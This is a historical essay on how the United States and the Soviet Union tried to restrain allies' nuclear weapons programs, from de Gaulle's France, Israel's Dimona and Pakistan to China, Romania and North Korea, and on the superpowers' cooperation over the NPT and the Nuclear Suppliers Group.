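Germans are again discussing who should protect them with nuclear weapons. Payne (2026) writes in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* that signing the NPT only "seemingly settled" the question of a German bomb. The German government is looking to France for additional protection. Höller (2026) reported in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* that the two countries set up a nuclear steering group in March 2026, apparently with the Trump administration's tacit approval. According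 to Badalassi and Gloriant, nuclear matters had been close to taboo between them since France left NATO's command in 1966.

The group is part of a French policy called "forward deterrence", which nine European countries had joined by July. That month a nuclear-capable French Rafale visited a German air base for the first time, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed that German conventional forces would take part in a French nuclear exercise, reportedly planned for September (Höller, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*, 2026). Germany also plans to have Europe's strongest conventional military by 2039, according to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026).

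Merz presents the French arrangement as an addition to NATO's. Germany still hosts American nuclear bombs and has aircraft that could deliver them if the American president gave the order. The French offer gives Germany a smaller role. German forces may help with conventional tasks, but France keeps the weapons and every decision about using them.

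## France, Israel and Pakistan: partners that built the bomb

The United States objected when France built the arsenal that now backs its offer to Germany. Israel and Pakistan also built the bomb while on good terms with Washington, and in each case American presidents objected for some years and then stopped, for different reasons. The Pakistani case is the most relevant to whether two blocs would restrain their members well, because the United States gave way there due to its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

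### De Gaulle's doubts

Charles de Gaulle made the French case for a national deterrent to President Kennedy in Paris in 1961. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), de Gaulle thought an American president would find it extremely hard to use nuclear weapons for Europe now that each superpower could destroy the other. He expected the United States to use them only if it felt its own territory directly threatened, and he thought the same was true of the Soviet Union and would be true of France.

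Kennedy answered that the United States would certainly be defeated if it lost Europe, and pointed to the American troops stationed there. De Gaulle said he believed him, but asked when Washington would use its nuclear weapons. He added that he would not know either if he were in Kennedy's place.

Kennedy then asked why the Germans should trust a French bomb if the French could not trust an American one. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic. The reply was weak, since de Gaulle himself said France would use its weapons only to protect itself. That view also suggests that no American promise could have satisfied him, because he doubted nuclear guarantees in general.

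De Gaulle had domestic reasons too. He told Kennedy that the French would not obey a state that was not responsible for their defence, and he partly blamed NATO's integrated command for the state of mind of the generals who had recently revolted against him. His foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, later told Kennedy that France had to look to its own future and had as good a case for nuclear weapons as the British, according to a record at the National Security Archive.

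### What Washington could withhold from France

France had decided on nuclear weapons by 1954, and weapons research was under way by 1956. In April 1958, shortly before de Gaulle returned to power, the government set a deadline of 1960 for the first test. France exploded its first device near Reggan, in the Sahara, in February 1960. NonPro Archive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964) links the turn towards weapons to the discovery of large uranium deposits in France. By 1962 French mines were producing 1,600 tons of uranium metal a year. Unlike South Korea, France had no foreign supplier that Washington could pressure.

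American policy was also inconsistent. Between 1958 and 1963 Eisenhower and Kennedy tried sharing American-owned weapons with France, then leaving it to work alone, then offering to sell it advanced submarines and missiles. Kennedy made his missile offer in December 1962, after agreeing to sell Polaris missiles to Britain, and de Gaulle turned it down within weeks. In August 1963 George Ball, the under secretary of state, sent Kennedy a memorandum, *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (Ball, 1963), advising against another attempt. Ball thought de Gaulle would accept American help only without political conditions, and that giving it on those terms would damage American interests in NATO.

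President Johnson settled the matter for a few years with *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964). It barred any help to French warheads or strategic delivery systems, including sales by private companies, that would be likely to affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort. France already had the bomb, so by withholding help the United States could only delay the arsenal, lower its quality or raise its cost. A later State Department memorandum records that officials used the order to block exports of advanced computers for weapons design.

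Johnson did not put the alliance at stake. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk explained that the order required officials to take equal care not to deny France anything else, and to cooperate with it as with any other ally. A harsher threat would have been hard to believe, because Washington could not easily defend West Germany without also protecting France, which lay behind it. De Gaulle removed the remaining leverage in 1966, when he took France out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave. Gerzhoy's theory predicts that coercion would be weak in such a case.

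### Nixon changes course

In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. Presidents Richard Nixon and Georges Pompidou tacitly agreed on the idea two months later, according to a summary of declassified documents in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011). At first the help was limited. Under a 1971 decision, the United States would make existing French missiles more reliable but would not help develop new ones.

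The French soon wanted information about smaller warheads and submarine missiles. American law stood in the way of direct help with warheads, so officials discussed "negative guidance", in which the French would describe what they were doing and the Americans would tell them when they were going wrong. Henry Kissinger wanted the French defence minister to "drool" over what the Americans might offer. It isn't clear when this guidance began. In June 1975 President Ford approved further missile help, which covered ways of protecting French missiles from attack and some information on multiple warheads.

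In *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, published in WMD Junction, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais calls this a wise change. He argues that since Washington could not stop the French nuclear force, it might as well get involved. Doing so could strengthen the West against the Soviet Union, help Washington learn more about French weapons and keep France in the Western camp. He adds that, from what is publicly known, the Americans never supplied a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed alone.

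Helping France also gave Washington leverage, because it could withdraw the help. Nixon told Pompidou in June 1973 that his offer carried no "political price", but the summaries in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976* show that his officials attached one. In March 1974, after a dispute with France at an energy conference in Washington, the Pentagon planned to slow the existing programs and start no new ones. A year later, Kissinger told the defense secretary that they should "dribble this out" to keep control and leverage.

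The leverage may have helped to end the French sale to Seoul, but it had limits. In March 1976 Kissinger objected to France's sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, refused to stop it. Sauvagnargues called the American campaign against French nuclear exports "tendentious", according to the State Department volume. Two months later Ford confirmed that the missile help would continue. France abandoned the sale in 1978, but by then Pakistan was working on another route to the bomb.

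### Kennedy demands to see Dimona

Israel's reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, was also French. American intelligence discovered it shortly before Kennedy took office in 1961, and he worried about it more than about most foreign problems. He told Couve de Murville that if Israel got the bomb, the world would blame France for supplying the uranium and the United States for its financial aid. He also expected the Soviet Union to exploit an Israeli bomb to regain influence among the Arab states.

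In some ways Kennedy had less leverage over Israel than Ford later had over South Korea. The United States had not helped to build Dimona, and Israel had broken no international agreement, as the National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* points out. Washington did not supply the reactor's fuel and had no defence treaty with Israel that it could threaten to end. Kennedy could threaten only to withdraw American support, which Israel valued but many American voters wanted him to maintain.

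In April 1963 Kennedy asked for two American inspections a year, which both sides called visits. The frequency mattered because the State Department's scientists reckoned that an operator doing research would change the reactor's fuel about every two years, while one who wanted as much weapon-grade plutonium as possible would change it about every six months. An annual visit could miss the six-month fuel changes entirely. A January estimate had put Dimona's capacity at enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

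Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion replied with a warning about the danger of another Holocaust and asked for a security guarantee. Kennedy refused because such an open commitment would harm American relations with the Arab states. A guarantee might not have made much difference, since Ben-Gurion had said that neither a guarantee nor an alliance was enough without Israel's own strength. CIA analysts took this to mean that he was more interested in the weapons.

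Ben-Gurion resigned in June, just before he was due to receive Kennedy's bluntest letter. On 5 July Kennedy sent nearly the same text to his successor, Levi Eshkol, warning that America's commitment to Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol told the American ambassador that Israel would do what it had to for its security. He took about seven weeks to reply to Kennedy, and accepted a visit late in the year but avoided promising two a year. Ball suggested answering as if Eshkol had agreed to more than he had, and Kennedy's reply assumed that they agreed on "regular visits". The National Security Archive has the documents and a commentary on them.

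### What the visitors saw

Cohen and Burr write in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* that Israeli officials had stage-managed two earlier tours, in 1961 and 1962. The American ambassador complained that the second lasted only 45 minutes.

The first visit under the new arrangement took place on 18 January 1964, two months after Kennedy's assassination. Kennedy had wanted his experts to see the reactor before it started, because some sections become inaccessible afterwards. The Israelis told the three inspectors that the reactor had started on 26 December. The Israeli atomic energy commission's Hebrew website now dates the start of operations to July 1963. The team also saw an empty space about fifty feet square where their hosts said Israel might later build a pilot plant for separating plutonium.

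The inspectors found no sign of weapons work, though they thought Dimona was an ambitious project for such a small country. They recommended longer visits or larger teams, and warned that even these would not prove that the site was peaceful. The American atomic energy agency had already pointed out that visitors could not account for the nuclear material without access to the internal records. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, told *The Sunday Times* about a separation plant hidden underground.

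American scientists visited Dimona once a year until 1969. The National Security Archive concludes that the visits did little to prevent or deter the program, and Israel made its breakthrough to nuclear weapons while they were going on. No informant comparable to Taiwan's Colonel Chang is known to have worked at Dimona.

Johnson was less eager than Kennedy to confront the Israelis, but Kennedy might not have stopped them either. Even in the spring of 1963 he was looking for ways to accommodate domestic pressure for a more pro-Israeli policy, probably with the 1964 election in mind. And although a threat against the whole relationship got Eshkol to agree to a visit, his reply did not settle what the visitors would be able to see.

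### Nixon and Meir, 1969

When Nixon became president, he faced evidence that Israel would soon have the bomb. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) describes the secret policy review he ordered. The obvious way to put pressure on Israel was to withhold the F-4 Phantom, a fighter-bomber that Johnson had agreed to sell it without nuclear conditions. Some Pentagon officials wanted to do this. Kissinger advised Nixon in July 1969 that Israel would not take Washington seriously unless he withheld something that important, but that doing so would bring enormous political pressure at home. Nixon let the deliveries go ahead.

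On 26 September 1969, Nixon met Israel's new prime minister, Golda Meir, alone at the White House. Neither government has published a record of what they agreed, so historians have reconstructed it from later documents and behaviour. In the usual account, Israel agreed not to test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States agreed to stop inspecting Dimona and to stop pressing Israel to join the NPT. The inspections did end that year.

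The understanding drew on a phrase that Shimon Peres, then deputy defence minister, used in April 1963. When Kennedy unexpectedly asked him about Israel's intentions, Peres said that "we will not introduce nuclear weapons to the region". A White House adviser took this as a promise to do nothing in the nuclear field unless other countries in the region did. In 1968 Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that a weapon nobody had tested or advertised had not been introduced. American officials objected to this reading, but Nixon in effect accepted it a year later.

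Nixon made his decision partly because he recognized that it was too late to stop Israel from getting the bomb. Kissinger had suggested that stopping Israel from possessing it would be ideal, but that Washington's minimum aim might be to keep that possession from becoming an established international fact. At the time of the review, though, Nixon could still have withheld the Phantom jets. He gave up that leverage because using it would have done him too much harm.

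### Pakistan's aid, cut off and restored

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, began a bomb program in 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 made the program more urgent. Pakistan sought both plutonium and enriched uranium. It tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and it built centrifuges using designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. In 1978 and 1979, American officials worked out what Khan was doing. They discussed the "brutal" possibility that another country might destroy the Pakistani plants, according to the National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role in Pakistani "Shopping Expeditions"* (2021).

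Congress had by then passed two laws for cases like this one. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most American economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment equipment without placing all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 set similar penalties for reprocessing and for states outside the NPT's recognised five that exploded a nuclear device. Both laws allowed the president some exceptions but were meant to make the penalties nearly automatic. President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment in April 1979, but Pakistan kept enriching uranium. It had received little American military equipment since its 1965 war with India, so it had less to lose than Taiwan or South Korea.

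The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Washington wanted to arm the Afghan resistance, and with Iran hostile, Pakistan was the only practical route. In January 1980 Carter offered $400 million in aid to General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto. Zia dismissed the offer as "peanuts". In 1981 President Reagan offered $3.2 billion over six years, along with forty F-16 fighters, and Congress exempted Pakistan from the Symington Amendment for the same period.

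Reagan's officials could argue that a well-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb. According to the National Security Archive, they supported selling the F-16s with advanced radar on non-proliferation grounds, even though the CIA warned that Pakistan would share the technology with China. Unlike the 1979 aid, the new package was also large enough that losing it would hurt Pakistan.

### Reagan's letters to Zia

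In mid-1982 Reagan sent the diplomat Vernon Walters to Islamabad with a letter and what Walters called "incontrovertible" proof of Pakistan's weapons program. Zia was relaxed and courteous and said he knew nothing about it. Dawn's *US found Zia ul Haq most patriotic liar on nukes* recounts that Walters reported that either Zia was telling the truth or he was the most "superb and patriotic liar" Walters had ever met.

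That December, Reagan told Zia his limits for Pakistan's nuclear program in person at the White House. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel outside them. They did not cover uranium enrichment, the route Pakistan was taking to a bomb.

By the summer of 1984, American intelligence expected the enrichment plant at Kahuta to enable Pakistan to stockpile nuclear weapons. Officials described a "stark choice" between accepting this and ending the security relationship, and regarded either as a serious defeat (Burr 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*). Zia had told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above five percent, the level for reactor fuel. Washington wanted this promise in writing, and its agencies argued over what to threaten if he broke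 it.

Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid. He warned Reagan that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect the money to continue even if Pakistan began stockpiling weapons. The Pentagon preferred the phrase "gravest impact". In the letter he sent on 12 September, Reagan wrote that enrichment above five percent would have the same implications for the security relationship as the steps he had already ruled out, but he did not mention cutting aid. The ambassador's draft talking points did not mention penalties either, but included an assurance to Zia that Washington was "fully committed" to the common effort in Afghanistan.

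In his November answer, Zia denied any intention of building a bomb and did not mention the five percent limit. Reagan's staff were disappointed and considered holding back Sidewinder missiles for the F-16s, but other documents suggest that they did not intend to interrupt military aid. Pakistan later enriched well beyond five percent.

The same caution may have weakened a criminal prosecution. In July 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for trying to smuggle out krytrons, fast electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. State Department lawyers prepared to urge a vigorous prosecution, but a plea bargain let Vaid off with deportation. An official at Adelman's agency later conceded that the State Department might have been reluctant to push hard for fear of upsetting Pakistan.

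### The Pressler Amendment

Senators who distrusted these assurances wanted a law with clearer consequences, and in 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment. It allowed aid and arms sales to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one. The Reagan administration accepted the amendment because it was easier to satisfy than other proposals in Congress.

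Much depended on the word "possess", because Pakistan could make the parts of a bomb without possessing a device, as long as it did not assemble them or Washington could not be sure that it had. Zia told *Time* magazine in 1987 that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. Reagan still certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a device, and George H. W. Bush did the same in 1989.

Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most aid stopped, along with delivery of 28 F-16s that Pakistan was buying. The timing has convinced many Pakistanis that Washington enforced its law only once it no longer needed their country. They are probably at least partly right, although American intelligence also concluded that Pakistan had taken further steps towards assembled weapons during a crisis with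 India in 1990.

The cutoff came too late to prevent a Pakistani bomb. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton offered Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, aid and a way to resolve the F-16 dispute if Pakistan did not test, but it tested on 28 and 30 May. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries and began easing them within months. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help for another war in Afghanistan, and President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions.

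### How rivalry weakened American pressure

The Cold War gave Washington its reason to restrain allies and much of its power to do so, but it also gave Washington a reason to go easy on Pakistan. Dawn's *US found Zia 'most patriotic liar' on nukes, reveal declassified memos* (2012) reports that American officials concluded Zia was lying about his nuclear program but muted their criticism because he was helping against the Soviet Union. Burr finds that Washington gave Afghanistan priority over Pakistan's nuclear program throughout the 1980s.

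Pakistan's case complicates Snyder's argument that a bipolar world makes allies easier to press. Rivalry between two blocs can make a member temporarily indispensable, and the bloc's leader may then indulge that member even if it is small and poor. Because of Pakistan's location, Zia could close the supply route to the Afghan resistance, and he knew that Washington had no substitute. Taiwan had nothing similar to withhold in 1977 or 1988.

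Firmer pressure might not have worked. The officials who described the stark choice in 1984 thought Pakistan could end up with the bomb whichever option they took. Pakistan's much larger neighbour, India, had already exploded a nuclear device, and the cutoffs of 1979 and 1990 both failed. But neither cutoff was a very good test, because Washington had little aid to withdraw in 1979 and Pakistan had the materials for a bomb by 1990. The best time for a credible threat was between those years, when Pakistan was receiving billions of dollars and had not finished its work. It would probably have slowed the program, particularly the enrichment, but I doubt it would have removed Pakistan's wish for a bomb.

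### Bombs in the basement

*Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller 2015) disputes the usual view that Washington did little about friendly states' nuclear programs. It argues that Washington tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps, such as testing and turning a device into a usable weapon. Bell (2023) likewise counts the deals that kept these three arsenals opaque among the successes of American policy. A review of Rabinowitz's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (2014) describes the same informal deals less generously, as agreements to ignore the programs as long as nobody tested.

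Keeping the weapons out of sight had some value. An open test would have forced Israel's neighbours to respond, while an unconfirmed arsenal let them avoid the issue. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 without a bomb of its own. Israel has never declared its weapons or openly tested one, although some scientists attribute a flash that an American satellite detected over the southern oceans in 1979 to an Israeli test. Pakistan waited to test until 1998, after India had tested. South Africa never tested its bombs, and it dismantled them around 1990.

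It is harder to say how much of this Washington caused. Israel had its own reasons for silence. Eshkol told the American ambassador in 1963 that he did not want Egypt's president to be completely sure that Israel was not working on a bomb, and Ben-Gurion had also preferred to keep the Arab governments worried. An official announcement would have ended that uncertainty. Israel also had little territory for testing. American aid gave Pakistan's Zia a stronger reason to hold back, since Congress would have found it almost impossible to continue the aid after a test. The claim that Washington restrained its partners is therefore more convincing for Pakistan's decision not to test than for Israel's secrecy.

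Pakistan could also spread nuclear technology without testing a bomb. One of the limits Reagan set for Zia in 1982 was that Pakistan must not transfer the technology for nuclear devices. From 1987 Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. Libya also received a bomb design. Pakistan broke Reagan's limit without a visible explosion, and for years Washington either did not know the full extent of the sales or did not act on what it knew.

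## The Soviet Union's allies and the superpowers' shared interest

North Korea, a customer of Khan's, is one of three states on Lanoszka's list that had a defensive alliance with Moscow during the Cold War, along with China and Romania. Soviet leaders tried to restrain all three states' nuclear programs. China still tested a bomb in 1964, and North Korea tested one in 2006, about fifteen years after the Soviet Union broke up. Romania only separated a tiny amount of plutonium.

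### Khrushchev's promise to Mao

Mao Zedong asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help building a nuclear bomb in October 1954. Khrushchev advised him to develop China's economy and rely on Soviet protection, much as the United States later advised its own allies.

Three years later Khrushchev needed Mao's support. He had just survived an attempt by rivals to remove him, and communist parties from around the world were about to meet in Moscow. On 15 October 1957 the two governments signed a secret agreement in which the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and the data to make its own. Soviet engineers also helped China plan a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reactor for making plutonium. Both superpowers gave up nuclear secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing technology with allies, according to research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller summarised in the Watson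 Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019).

Khrushchev soon had reason to regret the promise. In August 1958 Mao shelled Quemoy without telling Khrushchev, who had been in Beijing only weeks earlier. The shelling could have drawn the Soviet Union into a war with the United States over some small islands, which is what Snyder calls entrapment. Moscow was also starting talks with Washington and London on a nuclear test ban. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it would not deliver the sample bomb for the time being, because the West might find out and the talks might suffer.

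In July 1960, while the Soviet and Chinese parties were quarrelling openly over ideology, Khrushchev recalled all Soviet experts from China. About 1,400 people left, more than 200 of them from the nuclear industry, and Soviet deliveries stopped. But much of the equipment for the Lanzhou uranium plant had already arrived. Chinese engineers finished the plant and produced weapon-grade uranium in January 1964. That October, China exploded a bomb made with it, code-named 596 after the date of the Soviet refusal, June 1959.

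The break probably delayed the Chinese bomb, but it also used up Moscow's leverage. Khrushchev withdrew nearly all Soviet help at once, as part of a wider quarrel, and made no clear offer to restore it if China gave up the bomb. Gerzhoy's theory requires both a threat and a promise, but China received only punishment. Moscow also cut off its help too late, after it had supplied the most important technology.

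Each superpower also considered force against China's nuclear program, but at a time when the other was not interested. In July 1963 Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev might cooperate against the program, but Khrushchev was not interested. In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear plants. Washington did not encourage it.

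### Fuel and technology in Eastern Europe

Moscow had much more control over its allies in Eastern Europe. After the war it took uranium from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia for its own bombs. According to political scientist Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Moscow also discouraged these countries from doing their own nuclear work. It relaxed this policy after December 1953, when President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a program of civilian nuclear help for countries that renounced the bomb. The Soviet Union launched a similar program and gave priority to Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland.

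The Soviet Union came to sell its allies power reactors, supply the enriched fuel and generally take the spent fuel back. An ally without its own enrichment plant therefore had no source of bomb material. The United States spent ten years trying to get a similar arrangement with Taiwan. In the early years the Soviet Union and its allies refused IAEA inspections of their facilities, arguing that Western governments might exploit the information, so outsiders had to trust Soviet supervision.

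It's hard to say how much of Eastern Europe's restraint came from this system. The Soviet Union also kept troops in East Germany, Poland and Hungary, and it invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep them under its control. The United States could not threaten South Korea or West Germany in the same way. The three Soviet allies that did seek the bomb had no Soviet garrisons by the end of 1958. But Bulgaria had none either, Czechoslovakia had none until 1968, and neither is on Lanoszka's list.

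### Romania buys from the West

Romania had been pulling away from Moscow since the early 1960s. It had asked the Soviet Union for power reactors, and when Moscow hesitated, it looked elsewhere. By 1967, according to Gheorghe, it planned to acquire power stations, breeder reactors and a reprocessing plant. In March of that year, its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania did not intend to build nuclear weapons because it couldn't, and added, "If it could, it probably would." A month later, the party leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, told the head of Israel's Communist Party that Romania had thought about building a bomb with Israel.

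In December 1967 Moscow offered Romania a power reactor on condition that Romania use Soviet enriched uranium and return the spent fuel. Romania could ignore the offer because Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany all wanted its business. It had already used competition between the British and the French to get a small research facility. Canada won the contract for power reactors with terms so generous that the head of its nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?" The CANDU reactors it sold make more plutonium than the type Moscow had offered.

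Romania signed the NPT but did not take it very seriously. Ceaușescu said of nuclear weapons in 1975 that "if we decide to produce them, we will produce them", with or without the treaty. He assured the Canadians in 1976 that if Romania ever tried to build a bomb, it would do so without Canada. An American company sold Romania a research reactor, and in 1978 a French firm sold it hot cells, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American competitor offered. In 1983 Ceaușescu ordered his scientists to use the cells to extract plutonium. Two years later they extracted about 100 milligrams, in an experiment that Romania hid from the IAEA until 1992, after his fall.

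Gheorghe classes Romania as a state that tried to hedge but ran out of suppliers. This is partly right, because Romania never found a seller for a full reprocessing plant. But the regime that wanted the option of a bomb fell in December 1989, and the next government may not have wanted one at all.

Romania's case also shows that a bloc leader can't control an ally's technology on its own if the other bloc will sell it. Moscow had offered a reactor with strict conditions, and Western countries undercut that offer. They did so both for commercial reasons and to reward Romania for its independence from Moscow.

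### North Korea's signature

North Korea depended on Soviet help for its early nuclear work. Soviet institutes trained its scientists, and in the 1960s the Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor at Yongbyon. By the 1980s the North Koreans were building a larger reactor there themselves, using a British design whose details were public. The reactor ran on natural uranium and was suited to producing plutonium.

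The Soviet Union brought North Korea into the NPT by making accession a condition of supplying the nuclear power stations it wanted. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985, and the two governments signed an agreement on a power station that month. Ten years earlier, Canada had similarly made ratification a condition of its CANDU sale to South Korea.

But North Korea long delayed the most important part of its obligation. The treaty gave it eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it did not do so until January 1992. Meanwhile, its new reactor, which had started up in 1986, ran without inspection. The Soviet Union never delivered the power stations, so North Korea lost its main incentive to comply.

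North Korea then lost much of its protection. In September 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the North Koreans in Pyongyang that Moscow would recognise South Korea. They replied that this would make the alliance meaningless and that they would have to obtain for themselves the weapons they had relied on the alliance for. The warning may have been a bargaining move, since the reactor was already running, but it is the clearest statement by a Soviet ally that losing Soviet protection was a reason to seek the bomb.

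When IAEA inspectors finally arrived in 1992, they found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty in 1993, froze its plutonium work under a deal with Washington in 1994, and left the treaty in 2003 after that deal collapsed. The bomb it tested in October 2006 almost certainly used plutonium from Yongbyon. By then North Korea had no patron with both the means and the will to stop it. China supplied much of its fuel and food but feared the regime's collapse more than its nuclear weapons.

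### Writing the treaty together

The French and Chinese tests made both superpowers more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) recounts how officials in Washington argued about whether to prevent all new arsenals, accept a few among allies or learn to live with many. Ireland had been proposing a treaty at the United Nations since 1958, and in 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft.

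Their main dispute was over NATO's plans to share nuclear weapons, above all the Multilateral Force. After Rusk gave way in 1966, the negotiators agreed on a text that barred nuclear states from transferring weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". The text ruled out a jointly owned fleet but did not mention American weapons on allied territory, so these could stay as long as Americans controlled them in peacetime. Moscow got a legal barrier to a German bomb, and Washington kept its existing NATO arrangements.

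In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They filled it in by January 1968, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July. They negotiated while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared these could upset the bipolar order and make war between them more likely.

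### Coe and Vaynman's theory of collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combine two views of the NPT in a game-theoretic model. Most earlier accounts treated the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which states without the bomb gave up the right to it in return for civilian nuclear help and a promise of eventual disarmament, or as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers imposed unequal rules on everyone else.

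Most governments in the model would rather go without the bomb than live in a world where many countries have it, and they will comply if they expect others to do the same. A few want the bomb regardless, so the superpowers have to coerce them. The superpowers can coerce a few states but not dozens, so enforcement depends on most states complying willingly, which they will do only if they expect the superpowers to restrain the rest.

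Each superpower also has to worry that the other will take advantage of it. A patron that forces an ally to stop its program angers the ally and may weaken its own side. If the other superpower lets its own allies build bombs, or offers to protect the ally under pressure, the first has done this for nothing. So each is willing to police its own side only if the other does too. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached the understanding privately, sometimes hid it, and made other states bear much of the burden.

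Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have agreed on a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting selected allies have the bomb. France and China then showed how difficult a nuclear-armed ally could be. To test their theory, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. They find that the data support its predictions, and they conclude that the treaty system substantially reduced the spread of the bomb, which earlier studies had doubted.

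The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their account of the treaty's origins in a review forum introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He thinks French and Chinese defiance mattered less than the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American cities, which made Washington and Moscow want to stabilise Europe. Moscow's main concern was West Germany. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had said privately that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

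India's 1974 test lets us compare these explanations. Moscow did not criticise the test, although India was a close partner. If the superpowers had been colluding to restrain their friends in general, Moscow should have objected. By then West Germany had signed the NPT, and a nuclear India could help balance China. In Nuti's view, both superpowers relaxed their opposition when they had more urgent aims, as Washington did with Pakistan in the 1980s.

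Coe and Vaynman's theory also fits some allies better than others. Moscow did nothing to shelter South Korea or Taiwan from American pressure, as the theory predicts, but it had no diplomatic relations with either and could hardly have become their patron. Romania is a harder test, because there a superpower had a real chance to exploit the other's restraint. The United States approved the sale of a research reactor to the country, although under safeguards. The superpowers certainly cooperated on the rules, but the evidence that each consistently policed its own side is weaker.

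### The exporters' group

India had made the plutonium for its nuclear test in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water. The test persuaded Washington that treaty promises were not enough and that exporters needed common rules. Bidgood and Potter's *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* compares this lesson with what Moscow had learned from helping China.

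In 1975 the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). France and West Germany joined reluctantly, after pressure from both superpowers. In January 1976 the group adopted guidelines that asked members to hold back from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and to require IAEA inspections on any they did sell. The Soviet Union regularly favoured strict rules in these meetings. Bidgood and Potter note that Washington agreed with Moscow more often than with France, West Germany or Japan.

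Bidgood and Potter report that this cooperation survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that for much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies senior American and Soviet officials met every six months to discuss the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Brezhnev's message about the Kalahari

The superpowers also worked together on individual countries. On 3 and 4 July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. On 6 August the Soviet government told Washington. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev asked President Carter for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging.

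The State Department's draft reply, Christopher (1977), *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, asked Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout, presumably so that American satellites could find it. Bidgood and Potter note that an American satellite had already photographed the area on 4 July, though it isn't clear when anyone in Washington studied the pictures. American officials were not sure that a test was imminent but decided to act anyway. A White House official quoted in a newspaper report of 30 August, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, said the discovery had set off a large diplomatic effort to persuade South Africa to stop.

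Moscow also approached Britain, France and West Germany. At the same time, it publicly accused the West of helping South Africa build a bomb, as the State Department (1977) noted in a cable of 22 August. The next day, Carter announced that South Africa had denied any intention of developing nuclear explosives. South Africa did not carry out the test.

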